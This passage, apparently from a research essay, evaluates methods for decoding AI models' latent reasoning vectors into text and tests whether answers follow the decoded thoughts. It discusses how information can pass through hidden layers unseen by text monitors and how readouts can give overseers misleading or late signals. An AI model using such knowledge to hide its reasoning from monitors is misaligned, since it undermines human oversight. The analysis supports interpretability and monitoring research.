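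The paper compares SentenceLens with the logit lens, an older tool that applies a token model's output layer to its middle states and lists the most probable tokens. When the output layer can't decode a middle state well, the list is often visibly incoherent, so the reader can tell something is wrong. Such failures are harder to notice with a sentence decoder, because it tends to write a well-formed sentence either way. The paper doesn't include a control with random vectors, which would show how often the decoder writes well-formed sentences from meaningless input.

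### A trace about fishing

The paper shows three traces, all from commonsense questions, a task where passing on the text worked at least as well as passing on the vectors. The most detailed trace is for a question about why a hungry person would go fishing. The options are to see the fish (A), have fun (B), catching fish (C), wet clothes (D) and killing (E). GPT-2 Large ran in continuous mode with contrastive contextual vectors and answered C. The middle column below paraphrases the decoded hidden states.

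| Step | Readouts from middle layers | Readout of the passed vector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Layer 19: people who eat a lot have more energy. Layer 22: a hungry person tries to relieve the hunger. | "If you are hungry, you are likely engaging in an activity that requires sustenance." |
| 2 | Layer 9: a hungry person is likely to eat. Layer 20: catching fish involves physical activity. | "Fishing is a common activity for those who enjoy the outdoors." |
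| 3 | Layer 4: fishing is common among people who enjoy catching fish. Layer 21: catching fish can be enjoyable. | "Fishing is a recreational activity that people engage in for fun." |
| 4 | Layers 9 and 21: catching fish provides food directly. | "Fishing is a recreational activity that people often engage in." |
| 5 | Layer 5: people often fish with friends, which is a good reason to go. | The answer marker, followed by C |

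Someone who read only the right-hand column would expect the answer to be B, because three sentences in a row describe fishing as a pastime and none connects it with food. The model instead answers C, that the person wants to catch fish. The passed vectors may have contained the connection while the decoder wrote a different continuation. Or the model may have chosen C from the question, which was still in its context and makes C the obvious choice. In either case, the decoded steps omit whatever led to the answer.

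Written reasoning isn't perfect here either. A GPT-2 trained to write out its steps produced two sentences that support C and a third that calls seeing the fish a primary motivation, then answered C. But its text did contain a reason for the answer.

The middle column shows the missing connection at layers 9 and 21 of step 4. This may be a success for SentenceLens, but other entries make me more cautious. In step 3, the sentence decoded from layer 4 begins with the same nine words as the passed sentence from step 2. The layer 9 readout in step 2 and the layer 5 readout in step 5 also closely resemble the sentence before them.

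This would be expected if the early layers had changed their input only slightly. SentenceLens would then be decoding the previous step again, and a reader could mistake the small differences for new reasoning. In the first step, before any predicted sentence vector has entered the model, all three traces show only layers 19 to 22. The lower layers may not have produced anything readable.

Another difficulty is that this trace shows only one or two of the 36 layers at each step, different ones each time, and the paper gives no rule for choosing them. With so many sentences available, a few are likely to mention the right answer, especially when the question and its options already contain most of the relevant words.

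The other two traces depend on similarly generous readings. In one, the question is why someone would take a bus to work. Hwang and colleagues point out that the correct answer, "commute", appears before the first step is complete. It appears at layer 20, but references to travelling appear at layers 19, 21 and 22, and "travel" was one of the wrong options.

The remaining question asks what men's hair begins to do as they age, causing a receding hairline. The model answered "thin out" instead of "fall out", which the paper describes as drift from early steps that correctly mentioned hair loss and balding. But the first passed sentence mentions decreasing hair volume, and the third mentions a thinning hairline. Both fit the model's answer at least as well as the correct one, so the trace could equally show the model reasoning towards the answer it gave.

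### Ratings and noise

Hwang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the sentences decoded from the passed vectors against written reasoning, scoring relevance, fluency, conciseness, soundness and interpretability from 1 to 5. The decoded chains mostly scored above 3 but below written reasoning, and soundness was their weakest area.

The instructions define the interpretability score as whether a human can clearly understand the argument, not whether the text reflects the model's computation. GPT-4o received only the question, the two chains and a reference answer, so a decoder that invented a clear argument would score well. The middle-layer readouts, which SentenceLens adds to ordinary decoding, appear only as unscored examples.

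The researchers disturbed the vectors only with random noise. They added it with a probability of 50%, either to the encoded input or the predicted output in discretised inference, or to the predicted vector that continuous inference passes on. Accuracy fell faster on arithmetic than on commonsense questions, and discretised inference withstood the noise better on both. Their explanation is that decoding to text removes small disturbances, whereas errors in continuous inference can persist and grow from step to step.

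The drop in accuracy shows that some of the vectors matter, but not which ones. The decoder writes the answer from the last vector, so noise there could spoil the answer even if the model ignored every earlier step. This could also partly explain why accuracy fell more on arithmetic, where the answer has to be an exact number, than on commonsense questions, where it is one of five letters. Adding noise only to the intermediate vectors would separate their effect from that of the last vector.

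Adding noise also can't show whether the answer follows the decoded content. That would require swapping one statement's vector for another's, and Hwang and colleagues report no such swap. Their evidence supports the claim that the passed vectors decode to understandable sentences, but doesn't test the stronger claim of transparency into the model's reasoning.

They also suggest using the decoded intermediate sentences as training targets, since the right answer often seems to appear early. This might improve accuracy, but it would reward the model for having states that decode to good reasoning, which would make the readouts less useful as an independent check on what the model does.

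### Sentence vectors without a decoder

*Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (Borazjanizadeh and McClelland, December 2025) describes a model that also learns sentence vectors by predicting what follows, but has no decoder that can turn those vectors back into sentences.

The Thought Gestalt model writes each sentence token by token. At the end-of-sentence marker, it takes the hidden state from layer 7 of 12, applies a linear layer and stores the result in a memory of up to 40 sentence vectors. While writing the next sentence, it can attend to that sentence's tokens and to the stored vectors, but not to the tokens of earlier sentences. The model is trained only on the usual next-token prediction loss. Gradients from this loss run back through the memory to the computations that produced the earlier vectors, so training improves a vector only by making it more useful for predicting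 later text, and the loss does not require the vector to preserve its own sentence.

This order is the reverse of the one in Hwang and colleagues' system, where the vector comes first and any text comes afterwards. Here the reader always has the sentence, but can't see what the vector kept of it or added from earlier sentences. The text the model writes doesn't show this either, because the model produces the sentence after the one the vector stands for, and draws on all the stored vectors and the words it has just written. Reconstruction accuracy and round trips can't be measured without another decoder.

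A copying test comes closest to a readout. After the sentence "The son of Michael is John", the model has to complete "The son of Michael is". GPT-2 can copy the name from the earlier tokens, while the Thought Gestalt model has to get it from the sentence's vector. GPT-2 gave the right name a higher probability, but the difference shrank as the training data grew from 12 million to 50 million tokens.

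In the reversed version, "The father of John is", the log-probability of the right name minus that of the wrong one rose from about −2.5 to −1.1. Even at −1.1, the model gave the wrong name about three times the probability of the right one, though the gap in GPT-2 didn't shrink steadily in the same way. The results suggest that the vectors encode names and something about how they relate, but recovering one name from a fixed template is much easier than reconstructing an arbitrary sentence.

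There is better evidence that the model relies on training these vectors. When Borazjanizadeh and McClelland stopped gradients from passing through the memory, perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next token, rose from 29.8 to 35.0. The full model reached 23.2 with 50 million training tokens, slightly better than a matched GPT-2's 24.0. But these results don't show what in the vectors is useful.

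The design also weakens Korbak and colleagues' architectural argument for monitoring text. In the Thought Gestalt model, a vector from layer 7 replaces the start token of the next sentence and enters at the bottom of the network. Information can therefore pass through seven more layers with each sentence without appearing in any word. Over 40 sentences, it can pass through 280 layers, compared with 12 in a GPT-2 of the same depth.

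Someone could train a decoder for these vectors after the fact, and the data would be easy to get because the model pairs every vector with a known sentence. The Sentence Gestalt model of 1990, which inspired the design, had a more limited readout that recovered who did what to whom from a single vector. A new decoder would show what information the vectors contain, but not which of that information the model uses to write later sentences.

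## Testing whether answers follow the decoded reasoning

Hwang and colleagues decoded the vectors between a question and its answer but did not swap in the vectors of a different statement to see whether the answer changed. Ouali and colleagues ran such a test on their model, FLaRe. Its vectors stand for a whole line of arithmetic instead of one sentence, so it is not a sentence-embedding model, but it has the same main parts: an encoder, a frozen decoder, and a network that generates vectors between the question and the answer.

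### A line of arithmetic in eight vectors

FLaRe solves school maths problems whose worked solutions contain only equations. For example, if Ann is 9 and her brother is twice her age, how old will he be in 3 years? The solution is 9 × 2 = 18, 18 + 3 = 21. The encoder, a one-billion-parameter Llama model, compresses these equations into eight vectors of 512 numbers each, which Ouali and colleagues call a latent thought. The decoder, a three-billion-parameter Llama model, learns to reconstruct the equations from the vectors alone and reproduces about 99% of unseen solutions exactly.

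The decoder can also write the solution in ordinary sentences. For this it receives the question as well, because the equations don't mention Ann or her brother. The sentences are easier to read but less trustworthy, since the decoder could take a number from the question that is missing from the vectors. The tests below use the equations, which the decoder writes without seeing the question.

To make the decoder tolerant of errors, the researchers replaced 30% of the encoder's input tokens with random ones during training and perturbed the vectors. They found that without these changes, a slightly misplaced thought vector tends to keep the solution's plan but may decode to different numbers.

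A second network has to produce a thought from the question, without seeing the solution. It uses flow matching, a close relative of the diffusion method in Meta's models. Let z be the encoded solution and ε a vector of random noise. Training mixes the two,

zₜ = (1 − t) · ε + t · z

where t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the finished thought). The network receives the mixture, t and the question, and learns to predict z − ε, the displacement from the noise to the thought. To generate a thought, the system starts from fresh noise and takes 20 steps, each a twentieth of the predicted displacement. If one of the numbers starts at −1 and should end at 2, the displacement is 3 and each step adds 0.15. In practice the prediction changes along the way, because at first the network has only the question to go on.

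The same network then writes the answer directly from the question and the thought, without using the decoder. The answer and the decoded equations are therefore separate outputs of one thought, and they can disagree. After one step, the model answered 55.3% of the test questions correctly, the same as after 20 steps, but the decoded equations gave the right answer for only 40.6%, compared with 61.3% after 20 steps. Ouali and colleagues explain that they trained the answering stage on rough, one-step thoughts. Running the model with very few steps to save time may have little effect on answer accuracy but make the decoded equations less accurate.

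In a second stage, the researchers trained the model on 100,000 new questions with known answers but no worked solutions. The model generated eight thoughts for each question. The software decoded them and kept those whose final number was right as new training targets. Another loss trained the model to answer correctly from its own thoughts. Direct accuracy rose to 59.1%. The software checked only the final number, so some of the equations it kept may have contained a wrong step.

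### The reading test

The reading test checks whether the decoded equations contain all the intermediate results and the final result from the reference solution, in the right order. For the question about Ann's brother, those results are 18 and then 21. FLaRe passed on 46.0% of the questions before self-training and 48.6% after.

For comparison, Ouali and colleagues tested Coconut, CODI and PCCoT, three earlier models that reason in vectors but have no decoder. They read each vector as the most probable token in the output vocabulary. CODI passed the test on 38.5% of the questions, Coconut on 19.1% and PCCoT on 7.8%. A model without reasoning steps, read at six extra positions, passed it on 3.8%, and random numbers of the same length matched at most 0.3% of the time.

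Such controls matter because a pattern in the vectors may come from the training format and not from reasoning. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) describes a stricter control, a model that keeps the training curriculum and the positions reserved for thoughts but doesn't feed the vectors back into the network. If its vectors show the same patterns as Coconut's, finding those patterns in Coconut isn't good evidence that the feedback produces them.

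FLaRe passed on half of the questions, even though its decoder reconstructs 99% of solutions. The model can generate a wrong thought, and the test also fails correct solutions that use different steps. Since the final number has to be right too, FLaRe could hardly have passed on more than the 61.3% of questions where its decoded equations gave the right answer. For about three quarters of those questions, the equations contained all the reference values in order.

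The score therefore mostly measures how often the model's thoughts contain the expected solution. If the model had calculated Ann's brother's age as 11 by adding 2 instead of doubling, a faithful readout would show 11 and fail the test.

### Changing Ann's age

The twin test shows whether the answer depends on the thought. Ouali and colleagues changed one number in a test question to create a twin with a different answer. In Ann's case:

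1. In the twin question, Ann is 8 instead of 9. The solution becomes 8 × 2 = 16, 16 + 3 = 19.
2. The model works on the twin question, and the researchers save its thought.
3. They give the model the original question, in which Ann is 9, but replace its thought with the saved one.
4. If the model answers 19, it has followed the thought. If it answers 21, it has relied on the question. Any other number counts as neither.

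The researchers changed only numbers that appear once in the question and are used in only one step. They also required that every result remain a whole number and that neither the new number nor the new answer appear in the original solution. This left 824 pairs from the 1,319 test questions. The last column of the table covers only pairs where the model answers both questions correctly without intervention.

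| Model | Twin's answer | Neither | Original answer | Twin's answer, where the model can solve both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 97.2% | 2.5% | 0.2% | 99.9% |
| FLaRe | 39.7% | 51.6% | 8.7% | 91.4% |
| FLaRe after self-training | 37.3% | 47.7% | 15.0% | 76.1% |
| CODI | 31.8% | 48.4% | 19.8% | 68.4% |
| PCCoT | 27.7% | 51.6% | 20.8% | 62.3% |
| Coconut | 7.3% | 63.2% | 29.5% | 19.2% |

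The comparison in the first column is unfair to the models that reason in vectors. The model with written reasoning received correct steps that the researchers had recalculated, while the others received their own reasoning about the twin question, which was often wrong. When FLaRe gave neither answer, it also got the twin question wrong without a swap in 98% of cases before self-training and 96% after.

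The last column is a fairer comparison, and 91.4% is strong evidence that FLaRe's answers depend on its thoughts. These questions are presumably easier, and the model might often have answered them without a thought, yet it usually followed the swapped thought even though it contradicted the question. However, the result covers a limited set of problems, since the figures in the table imply that FLaRe could solve both questions in at most 43% of the pairs.

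Self-training made the model more accurate but reduced its faithfulness from 91.4% to 76.1%. Ouali and colleagues note that the model relies slightly more on the question afterwards. A likely reason is that the second stage rewarded correct answers even when the thought was wrong, which trains the model to override its thoughts. This helps accuracy, but the decoded equations then account for fewer of the answers.

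The researchers also replaced the thoughts in other ways and measured accuracy on the original questions.

| Thought given to the model | FLaRe | FLaRe after self-training |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | 55.3% | 59.1% |
| An average thought | 47.4% | 47.3% |
| None | 40.6% | 39.3% |
| Another question's | 5.9% | 21.6% |

Removing the thought lowered the first version's score by about 15 percentage points, but replacing it with an average thought avoided nearly half of that loss. An average thought contains no information about the particular question, so this part of the benefit seems to come from having something familiar in those positions. The thought's content accounts for only about eight points. An experiment that only removed thoughts would overstate how much their content helps.

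### The decoded value and the answer

Ouali and colleagues combined the twin test with a readout. For pairs where the edit changes an intermediate value, such as from 18 to 16, they checked whether the decoded thought showed the new value and whether the answer matched the twin's. The table divides the pairs into the four possible outcomes, calculated from their published percentages and labelled with Ann's numbers.

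| Model | Text shows 16, answer 19 | Text shows 16, another answer | Text lacks 16, answer 19 | Text lacks 16, another answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLaRe | 40.5% | 40.5% | 3.6% | 15.4% |
| FLaRe after self-training | 41.8% | 39.7% | 2.3% | 16.2% |
| CODI | 16.1% | 8.7% | 24.2% | 51.0% |
| PCCoT | 13.5% | 19.2% | 21.4% | 45.9% |
| Coconut | 6.4% | 38.3% | 2.5% | 52.8% |

FLaRe has far more successes (first column) than the baselines. CODI's answers often followed the swapped thought even though the vocabulary readout didn't show the new value. Coconut's vectors often showed the new value, but its answers didn't follow it.

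Before self-training, FLaRe's answer followed the twin in 50% of the pairs where the decoded thought showed the twin's value and 19% of those where it didn't. The decoded thought therefore helps to predict the answer, but a reader who saw 16 in it and expected 19 would still have been wrong half the time. Ouali and colleagues point out that when the answer followed the twin, the decoded thought showed the twin's value in over 90% of cases. That figure is less informative, because the decoded thought showed the value in 81% of all pairs.

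Some of the pairs in the second column may not be readout failures. According to the researchers, most of them arose because the thought went wrong after the changed value. In such a case, the decoded equations might be 8 × 2 = 16 and 16 + 3 = 20. An answer of 20 would match them, but the test counts it as not following the twin. Comparing each answer with the last number in the decoded equations would settle this, but the published tables don't include that comparison.

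A more basic problem is that the swapped thought contains the twin's final answer, 19, as well as its intermediate value, 16, so the model could copy the 19 and ignore the 16. The results show that the answer depends on the thought, but not that it depends on each decoded step. Because the encoder accepts any equations, a researcher could encode only 8 × 2 = 16 and supply that as the thought. An answer of 19 would then suggest that the model continued from the intermediate result. An answer of 16 would suggest that it copied the last number in the thought, and 21 would suggest that it worked from the question. Ouali and colleagues don't report this experiment.

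### Agreement scores

An easier way to check a readout is to have another model judge whether the readout fits the answer. *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (Zhao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trains a single network to reason in vectors and to put those vectors into words. The training adds two losses, one for the correct answer and one for recovering the written reasoning steps from the vectors. The network decodes the vectors without access to the question or the image. The vectors are hidden states that the network feeds back into itself, so this isn't a sentence-embedding model either.

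Zhao and colleagues tested faithfulness by having GPT-4o rate, from 0 to 1, how well the decoded reasoning agreed with the final answer on held-out questions about images. Average ratings for the three versions of their model were 0.49 to 0.53 when the answer was correct and 0.24 to 0.27 when it was wrong. They conclude that the decoded text reflects genuine reasoning and isn't a generic explanation produced afterwards.

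The gap doesn't establish this, because it could arise even if the answer never depended on the decoded reasoning. Suppose a question has four options and the decoded text supports the right one 60% of the time, regardless of what the model answers. When the answer is right, the text and the answer agree 60% of the time. When it is wrong, they agree only if the text supports the same wrong option, which happens about 13% of the time if the remaining 40% is spread evenly over the three wrong options. In real models, easy questions would widen the gap further, since they tend to produce both good reasoning and right answers.

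Swapping a thought leaves the question the same, so if the answer changes from 21 to 19, the question's difficulty can't be the cause.

The low score for wrong answers is also a warning that the decoded text may not describe what led to the answer. If it did, it would contain the mistake, and so should agree with wrong answers about as well as with right ones. Agreement was weakest for wrong answers, which is when the text would be most useful to a person checking the model's reasoning.

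In an arithmetic example from Zhao and colleagues, a ship travels at 10 miles per hour from 1 to 4 PM and returns at 6 miles per hour, and the model must work out how long the return takes. The decoded reasoning was correct (4 − 1 = 3, 3 × 10 = 30, 30 / 6 = 5), but the model answered 2. The researchers call this unfaithful and say "self-explainable" should mean that the vectors can be decoded and carry some signal about the reasoning, not that the reasoning is fully transparent.

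They also compared their model with Heima, an earlier system that trains a separate decoder for each of its three reasoning steps. On MathVista, a collection of maths questions about images, the agreement score was 0.210 for their model and 0.167 for Heima. They attribute the higher score to using the same network for reasoning and decoding. The difference is 25% in relative terms but only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their model also answered more MathVista questions correctly (65.1%, against 59.9%), which would raise its agreement score somewhat if agreement is again higher for correct answers. Its agreement score on MathVista was less than half the 0.448 it reached on the held-out questions, which resembled its training data.

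The comparison is more informative about decoding than about faithfulness. GPT-4o also rated, from 1 to 5, how closely the decoded text matched the reference reasoning. The best version of the shared model scored 3.27 for descriptions of the image and 3.42 for the reasoning itself, while Heima scored 2.7 and 3.2. Heima's decoders have eight billion parameters each and the shared model has three billion, so decoding the vectors well doesn't require a separate, larger decoder. Training the vectors to be decodable probably matters more, though the two systems differ in too many ways to be sure. Neither comparison shows whether changing the decoded content would have changed an answer.

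### When a model doesn't need its latent steps

In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe used early stopping to find out which latent steps a model needs. They ran Coconut and CODI with the end-of-reasoning marker inserted after zero to five vectors instead of the usual six. On two sets of logic problems, the two models' answers rarely changed, even with no vectors, whereas models with written reasoning needed between 47% and 98% of their steps.

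The latent models had nevertheless scored higher on one of these collections than models trained to answer immediately. To find out why, the researchers used the same data to train models that could answer immediately, with written steps or with vectors. For Coconut, answering immediately was exactly as accurate as reasoning in vectors on both collections, and for CODI the difference was at most 0.4 percentage points. The earlier advantage probably came from training on worked solutions, not from the computation in the vectors.

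On arithmetic, where the models did need some of their vectors, the researchers searched the ten most probable vocabulary tokens for each vector. They found a complete reference solution for 65% to 93% of correct answers but only 24% to 36% of wrong ones, and they found solutions to unrelated problems 2% to 8% of the time. The higher figures come from a search that could also take numbers from the question. When the search could use only numbers found in the vectors, the recovery rate for correct answers fell to between 8% and 17% for three of the four models.

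Dilgren and Wiegreffe also changed numbers in the question and checked whether the decoded results changed to match. Their best result was with the smaller Coconut model, where they could verify a full line of reasoning in this way for 67% of correct answers when every check had to succeed. This supports a weaker conclusion than the twin test, because changing the question can change the vectors and the answer independently, whereas the twin test changes only the vectors. Dilgren and Wiegreffe describe their evidence as correlational and don't claim that the model uses the reasoning they recover.

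A model can also use a thought it doesn't need. FLaRe answered 40.6% of questions correctly without any thought, but only 5.9% when given another question's thought, so it must have used thoughts on many questions that it could have answered without them. Early stopping alone can't reveal this kind of dependence, so it is best to combine it with a swap.

For some models, both tests suggest that the content hardly matters. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* calls latent vectors faithful encodings of the reasoning, but when it tested a Coconut-style model, removing all the vectors changed 10.7% of the answers, and replacing them with another question's vectors changed only 2.5%. With written reasoning, the same replacement changed 95%. As with FLaRe's average thought, the presence of some vectors seems to have mattered more than which ones they were. The paper also reports that small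 edits in a direction chosen to favour the correct answer changed up to 24.1% of the answers. This shows that the vectors can influence the output, but not that the model normally uses the reasoning decoded from them.

A vector's effect on the answer can also depend on its position. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026), Liang and Pan paired short sequential problems that had the same final input but different intermediate results. They then replaced one problem's activations at a single position with the other's. Doing this at the marker that opens the reasoning switched the answer to the other problem's in 90.1% of cases. The rate was 80.1% at the first latent position, 71.5% at the second, and only 0.5% at the fifth. Even if the vector at the fifth position still decoded to the right intermediate result, changing it would have had almost no effect on the answer.

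### Running a twin test on sentence vectors

The percentages from these studies probably don't transfer to models such as Hwang and colleagues'. FLaRe was built to rely on its thoughts, and half of its solutions are no longer than about 21 tokens. But the twin test needs only a model that accepts a replacement vector, and sentence-level models suit it better than FLaRe does. FLaRe produces its whole solution at once, so the final answer is already in the thought that the researchers swap. A model that produces one vector per step can receive the vector for "Ann's brother is 16" before it has computed his age in three years. If it then answered 19, it couldn't have copied that number from the swapped vector.

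The result will be clearest if the swapped vector comes from a twin question that the model solves correctly. The decoder should take only the vector as input, as Hwang and colleagues' decoder does, so that its text can't include information taken directly from the question. Swapping in an average vector and a vector from an unrelated question would serve as controls.

Twins are harder to construct for ordinary prose, because changing a detail in a sentence rarely has one calculable consequence. Logic puzzles are a useful compromise, because editing their rules can switch the correct answer from one option to the other. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) describes such edits and applies its tests to checkpoints saved throughout training. Repeating a test in this way seems worthwhile for any model that developers continue to train, since FLaRe's answers followed its thoughts less often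 after 1,600 further updates.

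## ParaScopes: a sentence decoder attached to an ordinary token model

An ordinary token model has no sentence vectors, but a researcher can train a map from its internal activations to SONAR's space and run SONAR's decoder on the result. In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model. They took its activations at a paragraph break and tried to decode the paragraph it was about to write. They could then compare every readout with the text Llama wrote.

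### From a paragraph break to a SONAR vector

Llama separates paragraphs with a token that stands for two line breaks. At that token, the model has finished one paragraph but has not yet written any of the next.

1. A larger model, Gemma 2 27B, turned web texts into writing requests that gave a title, a vague list of topics and a length. Llama's answers to these requests supplied the paragraphs.
2. At each paragraph break, the researchers recorded what the attention and feed-forward parts of the last 12 of Llama's 28 layers had computed. This gave them tens of thousands of numbers, which they normalised and combined into one long vector, a.
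3. SONAR's encoder turned the paragraph that followed into a vector, x.
4. Using 100,000 such pairs, they trained a linear map, x̂ = Wa + b, to predict x from a.
5. For a new paragraph break, the map produces x̂ and SONAR's decoder turns it into text.

According to a longer blog post, also titled *ParaScopes*, the map was trained on squared error, so it has the same averaging problem as Meta's regression model. Its loss on held-out paragraphs was 0.784. If the SONAR vectors were normalised to a variance of 1, as the post suggests, always predicting the average vector would give a loss of 1, so the map accounted for only about 22% of the variation between paragraphs. A larger map with two hidden layers reached 0.758, but its decoded text was hardly better.

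### A copy of the model with no context

The rival method uses Llama itself as the decoder. The researchers gave a second copy of the model a prompt containing only a start marker and a paragraph break. They replaced the copy's activations at the break with the saved ones and let it write up to 128 tokens. This requires no training. The copy can't attend to the original request or the earlier paragraphs, so it has to get anything specific from the transferred activations or guess it. An earlier paper, *Extracting Paragraphs from LLM Token Activations* (Pochinkov, Benoit and colleagues), found that such a transfer carries significant information about the next paragraph.

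For comparison, the researchers also ran the blank copy without transferred activations, and with the first one, five or ten tokens of the real paragraph. They excluded cases where those tokens would reveal more than half of the text. To show what a good result would look like, they had Llama generate the paragraph again from the full context, and had SONAR encode and decode the real paragraph.

The second column of the table gives the average cosine similarity to the real paragraph, measured with a separate embedding model. For the other two columns, GPT-4o-mini compared the texts using a written scale.

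| Source of the text | Similarity | Related subject or closer | At least moderate detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank copy, no activations | 0.20 | 4% | – |
| Blank copy, five true tokens | 0.50 | 55% | 17% |
| Blank copy, Llama's activations | 0.43 | 43% | 15% |
| Linear map and SONAR decoder | 0.55 | 76% | 3% |
| Llama with the full context | 0.82 | 99% | 79% |
| SONAR encoding and decoding | 0.94 | – | – |

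The 0.94 shows that SONAR's reconstruction errors explain little of the gap. The 0.82 is a more realistic target, because Llama chooses tokens partly at random and so would not write exactly the same paragraph twice.

Pochinkov and colleagues conclude that the activations contain information equivalent to roughly five future tokens. This comparison is convenient but loose, because five tokens such as "Understanding your migraine triggers is" reveal most of a paragraph's topic, while five tokens of a stock phrase reveal almost nothing. They also point out that embedding models can overweight the first few tokens of a text, which would favour the baselines that copy those tokens exactly. Some of the information at the break concerns only the paragraph's first token, which the model has to compute there, rather than the paragraph as a whole.

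### Topic and detail

The SONAR map was much better at identifying the subject, but the blank-context copy reached a moderate level of detail five times as often. The subject threshold is generous: history and archaeology would count as related, so the map's 76% doesn't mean that it found the exact topic that often.

One of the published examples is a paragraph about a poetry conference in Toronto in May 2015. The SONAR readout describes a poetry conference with a similar name, but places it in Cologne in 2019 and calls it the event's 35th anniversary. The blank-context copy also describes a conference, but leaves placeholders for the year, the location and even the field. Both methods recovered the kind of paragraph that was coming, and the SONAR map also recovered poetry, but neither recovered the city or the year. The placeholders make the missing details obvious, but a reader would need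 the real paragraph to recognise that the specifics from SONAR's decoder are false.

The main risk of attaching a decoder to activations is that the map and the decoder can turn little more than a topic into a paragraph with names, places and dates. The map learns from 100,000 paragraphs where texts on a given topic tend to lie in SONAR's space, and the decoder learned from its own training data what sentences in that region usually contain. An evaluation that measured only overall similarity would rank this readout above the copy's.

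The missing details may have been absent from the activations, present in a form the map couldn't use, or lost when the map averaged over possible paragraphs. The copy's 15% doesn't establish that the activations contained more detail than the map extracted, because the copy reached 17% with only five true tokens and so can produce a fair amount of detail from a good start. Neither score shows that Llama had already determined the details at the break.

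According to the *ParaScopes* post, GPT-4o-mini judged only 1.9% of the SONAR readouts to be mostly coherent, compared with 53.0% for the copy. For a paragraph about migraines, for example, the SONAR readout says three times, in slightly different words, that understanding symptoms helps to manage and prevent them. The post attributes this to the squared-error loss and suggests training on the decoder's token probabilities instead, as Dragunov and colleagues do in SONAR-LLM. That would probably make the text more fluent, and it might recover more detail. If it improved only the fluency, though, readers could no longer use incoherence as a sign that a readout may be unreliable.

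### Outlines of whole documents

The researchers also tried to decode a plan for the whole document before Llama had written any of it. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model summarised each finished text as a short list of points, and SONAR encoded the list as a vector. They then trained a linear map to predict this vector from Llama's activations at the line break after the request.

The results were weaker for outlines than for single paragraphs. The decoded outline matched the subject at least moderately in 54% of cases and shared at least minimal detail with the reference outline in 24%. For single paragraphs, the paper reports the share with at least minimal detail as 57% in one place and 52% in another. One outline should have covered the discovery of *Homo floresiensis*, a small extinct human species, but the decoded version listed "small-scale dinosaurs" and a dinosaur from the 2nd century.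 The decoded outline for a text about student loans consisted mostly of the words "Increased Expenditure".

Pochinkov and colleagues suggest that a model of this size either doesn't plan whole outlines or doesn't represent them in a way that a linear map can extract. SONAR could also be the cause, because its developers trained it mainly on sentences, so a numbered list is an unusual input. Encoding and decoding the reference outlines would show how much SONAR loses. Even the subject matches are weak evidence of a plan, since the request had just named the subject.

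### Predicting a paragraph without finding a plan

The same problem affects the paragraph results. The study counts a model as planning at paragraph scale if researchers can decode information about a paragraph from the model's activations before the model writes it. The researchers acknowledge that a sufficiently complex probe might infer a plan the model doesn't have, because what comes next is correlated with what the activations do represent. They also note that failing to decode a plan doesn't rule one out.

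A linear map reduces the first risk but doesn't remove it. Suppose the activations represent only that the article is about migraines and is nearly over. The map could learn that such articles usually end with advice on managing symptoms, and its prediction would often be right even though Llama had not yet represented that advice.

The study has no baseline that predicts the next paragraph from the earlier text alone. That baseline is important because the input text can explain much of a decoder's performance. Li and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct the input text from Llama's activations, then had a language model answer questions from the reconstruction. On most of their tasks, this method did about as well as a verbalizer that read the activations directly.

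A sentence-level model could provide the missing baseline. *Using Base LCM to Monitor LLMs*, a blog post about predicting a language model's output with Meta's regression design, reports a cosine similarity of 0.53 for its predictions of the next paragraphs, which may not be on the same scale as the 0.55 for the SONAR map. If a model that read only the text did equally well on the same paragraphs, the activations would add nothing to the prediction.

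Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, object to this definition of planning because a probe could predict many future tokens of a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, although counting requires no plan. They say a model plans only if it has an internal representation that causes it to write the planned word and also shapes the words leading up to it. In "Someone who handles financial records is", a representation of "accountant" should make the model choose "an" over "a". They found evidence of this in the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3 and weaker signs in smaller versions. A SONAR readout can't show that either condition holds, because it reads the model's activations without changing them.

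### Which experiments change the activations

In the blank-context method, the researchers do intervene, by putting activations into a running model. The model's output changes, so the activations can steer the text. In a further experiment, they asked for a paragraph about cleaning a house followed by one about either kidney disease or monster trucks. They saved the activations at the paragraph break in both versions and combined the lower layers of one with the upper layers of the other.

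In the blank copy, swapping any of the first 25 of 42 layers made little difference to the topic. Layers 25 to 35 had the largest effect, and the effect jumped again at the final layer, which the researchers attribute to that layer's direct influence on the first token. The test used Gemma-2-9B, not the Llama model used for the SONAR map, and *ParaScopes* reports that the test covered only this one pair of topics. For each setting, the researchers generated 64 texts and kept the best match, so the result shows what the activations can produce but not their typical output.

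It also doesn't show what the original model relies on. The blank copy has nothing else to use, but the original can attend directly to the words "monster trucks" in the request. Two other studies made swaps with the original context in place, and the effects were often small.

Hanna and Ameisen asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduced a new animal. For some models, a probe on the prompt's last token predicted the animal fairly well. Hanna and Ameisen then replaced that token's activations in every layer with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The other animal appeared in fewer than 10% of cases, and the models usually still introduced the original one.

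In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) studied rhyming couplets, where the end of the first line determines the rhyme for the second. In the largest models of three families, probes found information about the coming rhyme at the line break. But swapping the activations there redirected the rhyme in only one model, Gemma-3-27B, where it worked 63% of the time at the best layer. In a three-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the size that Pochinkov and colleagues used, swapping the activations at every layer at the line break never produced the other rhyme. Swapping them at the first line's rhyme word produced it 87% of the time, so the model was evidently still getting the rhyme from that word.

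A paragraph break may work differently from a line break in a poem. To test this directly, researchers could keep Llama's full context, replace the activations at the break with those from another document, and see which topic the next paragraph follows. They would need to keep that paragraph's original first token, since changing the opening word could be enough to redirect it. Pochinkov and colleagues don't report this test, and they leave open to what extent the signals they decode are causal.

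ParaScopes examined when the information appears by applying the blank-context method to tokens around the paragraph break in Gemma-2-9B. Averaged over 20 pairs of topics, similarity to the second topic was 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. The request specified the second topic from the start, so the model had access to it throughout, and the low early score means only that this method didn't detect it in those tokens. The method therefore gives someone monitoring a model almost no warning before the paragraph begins.

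### A vector that the model never receives

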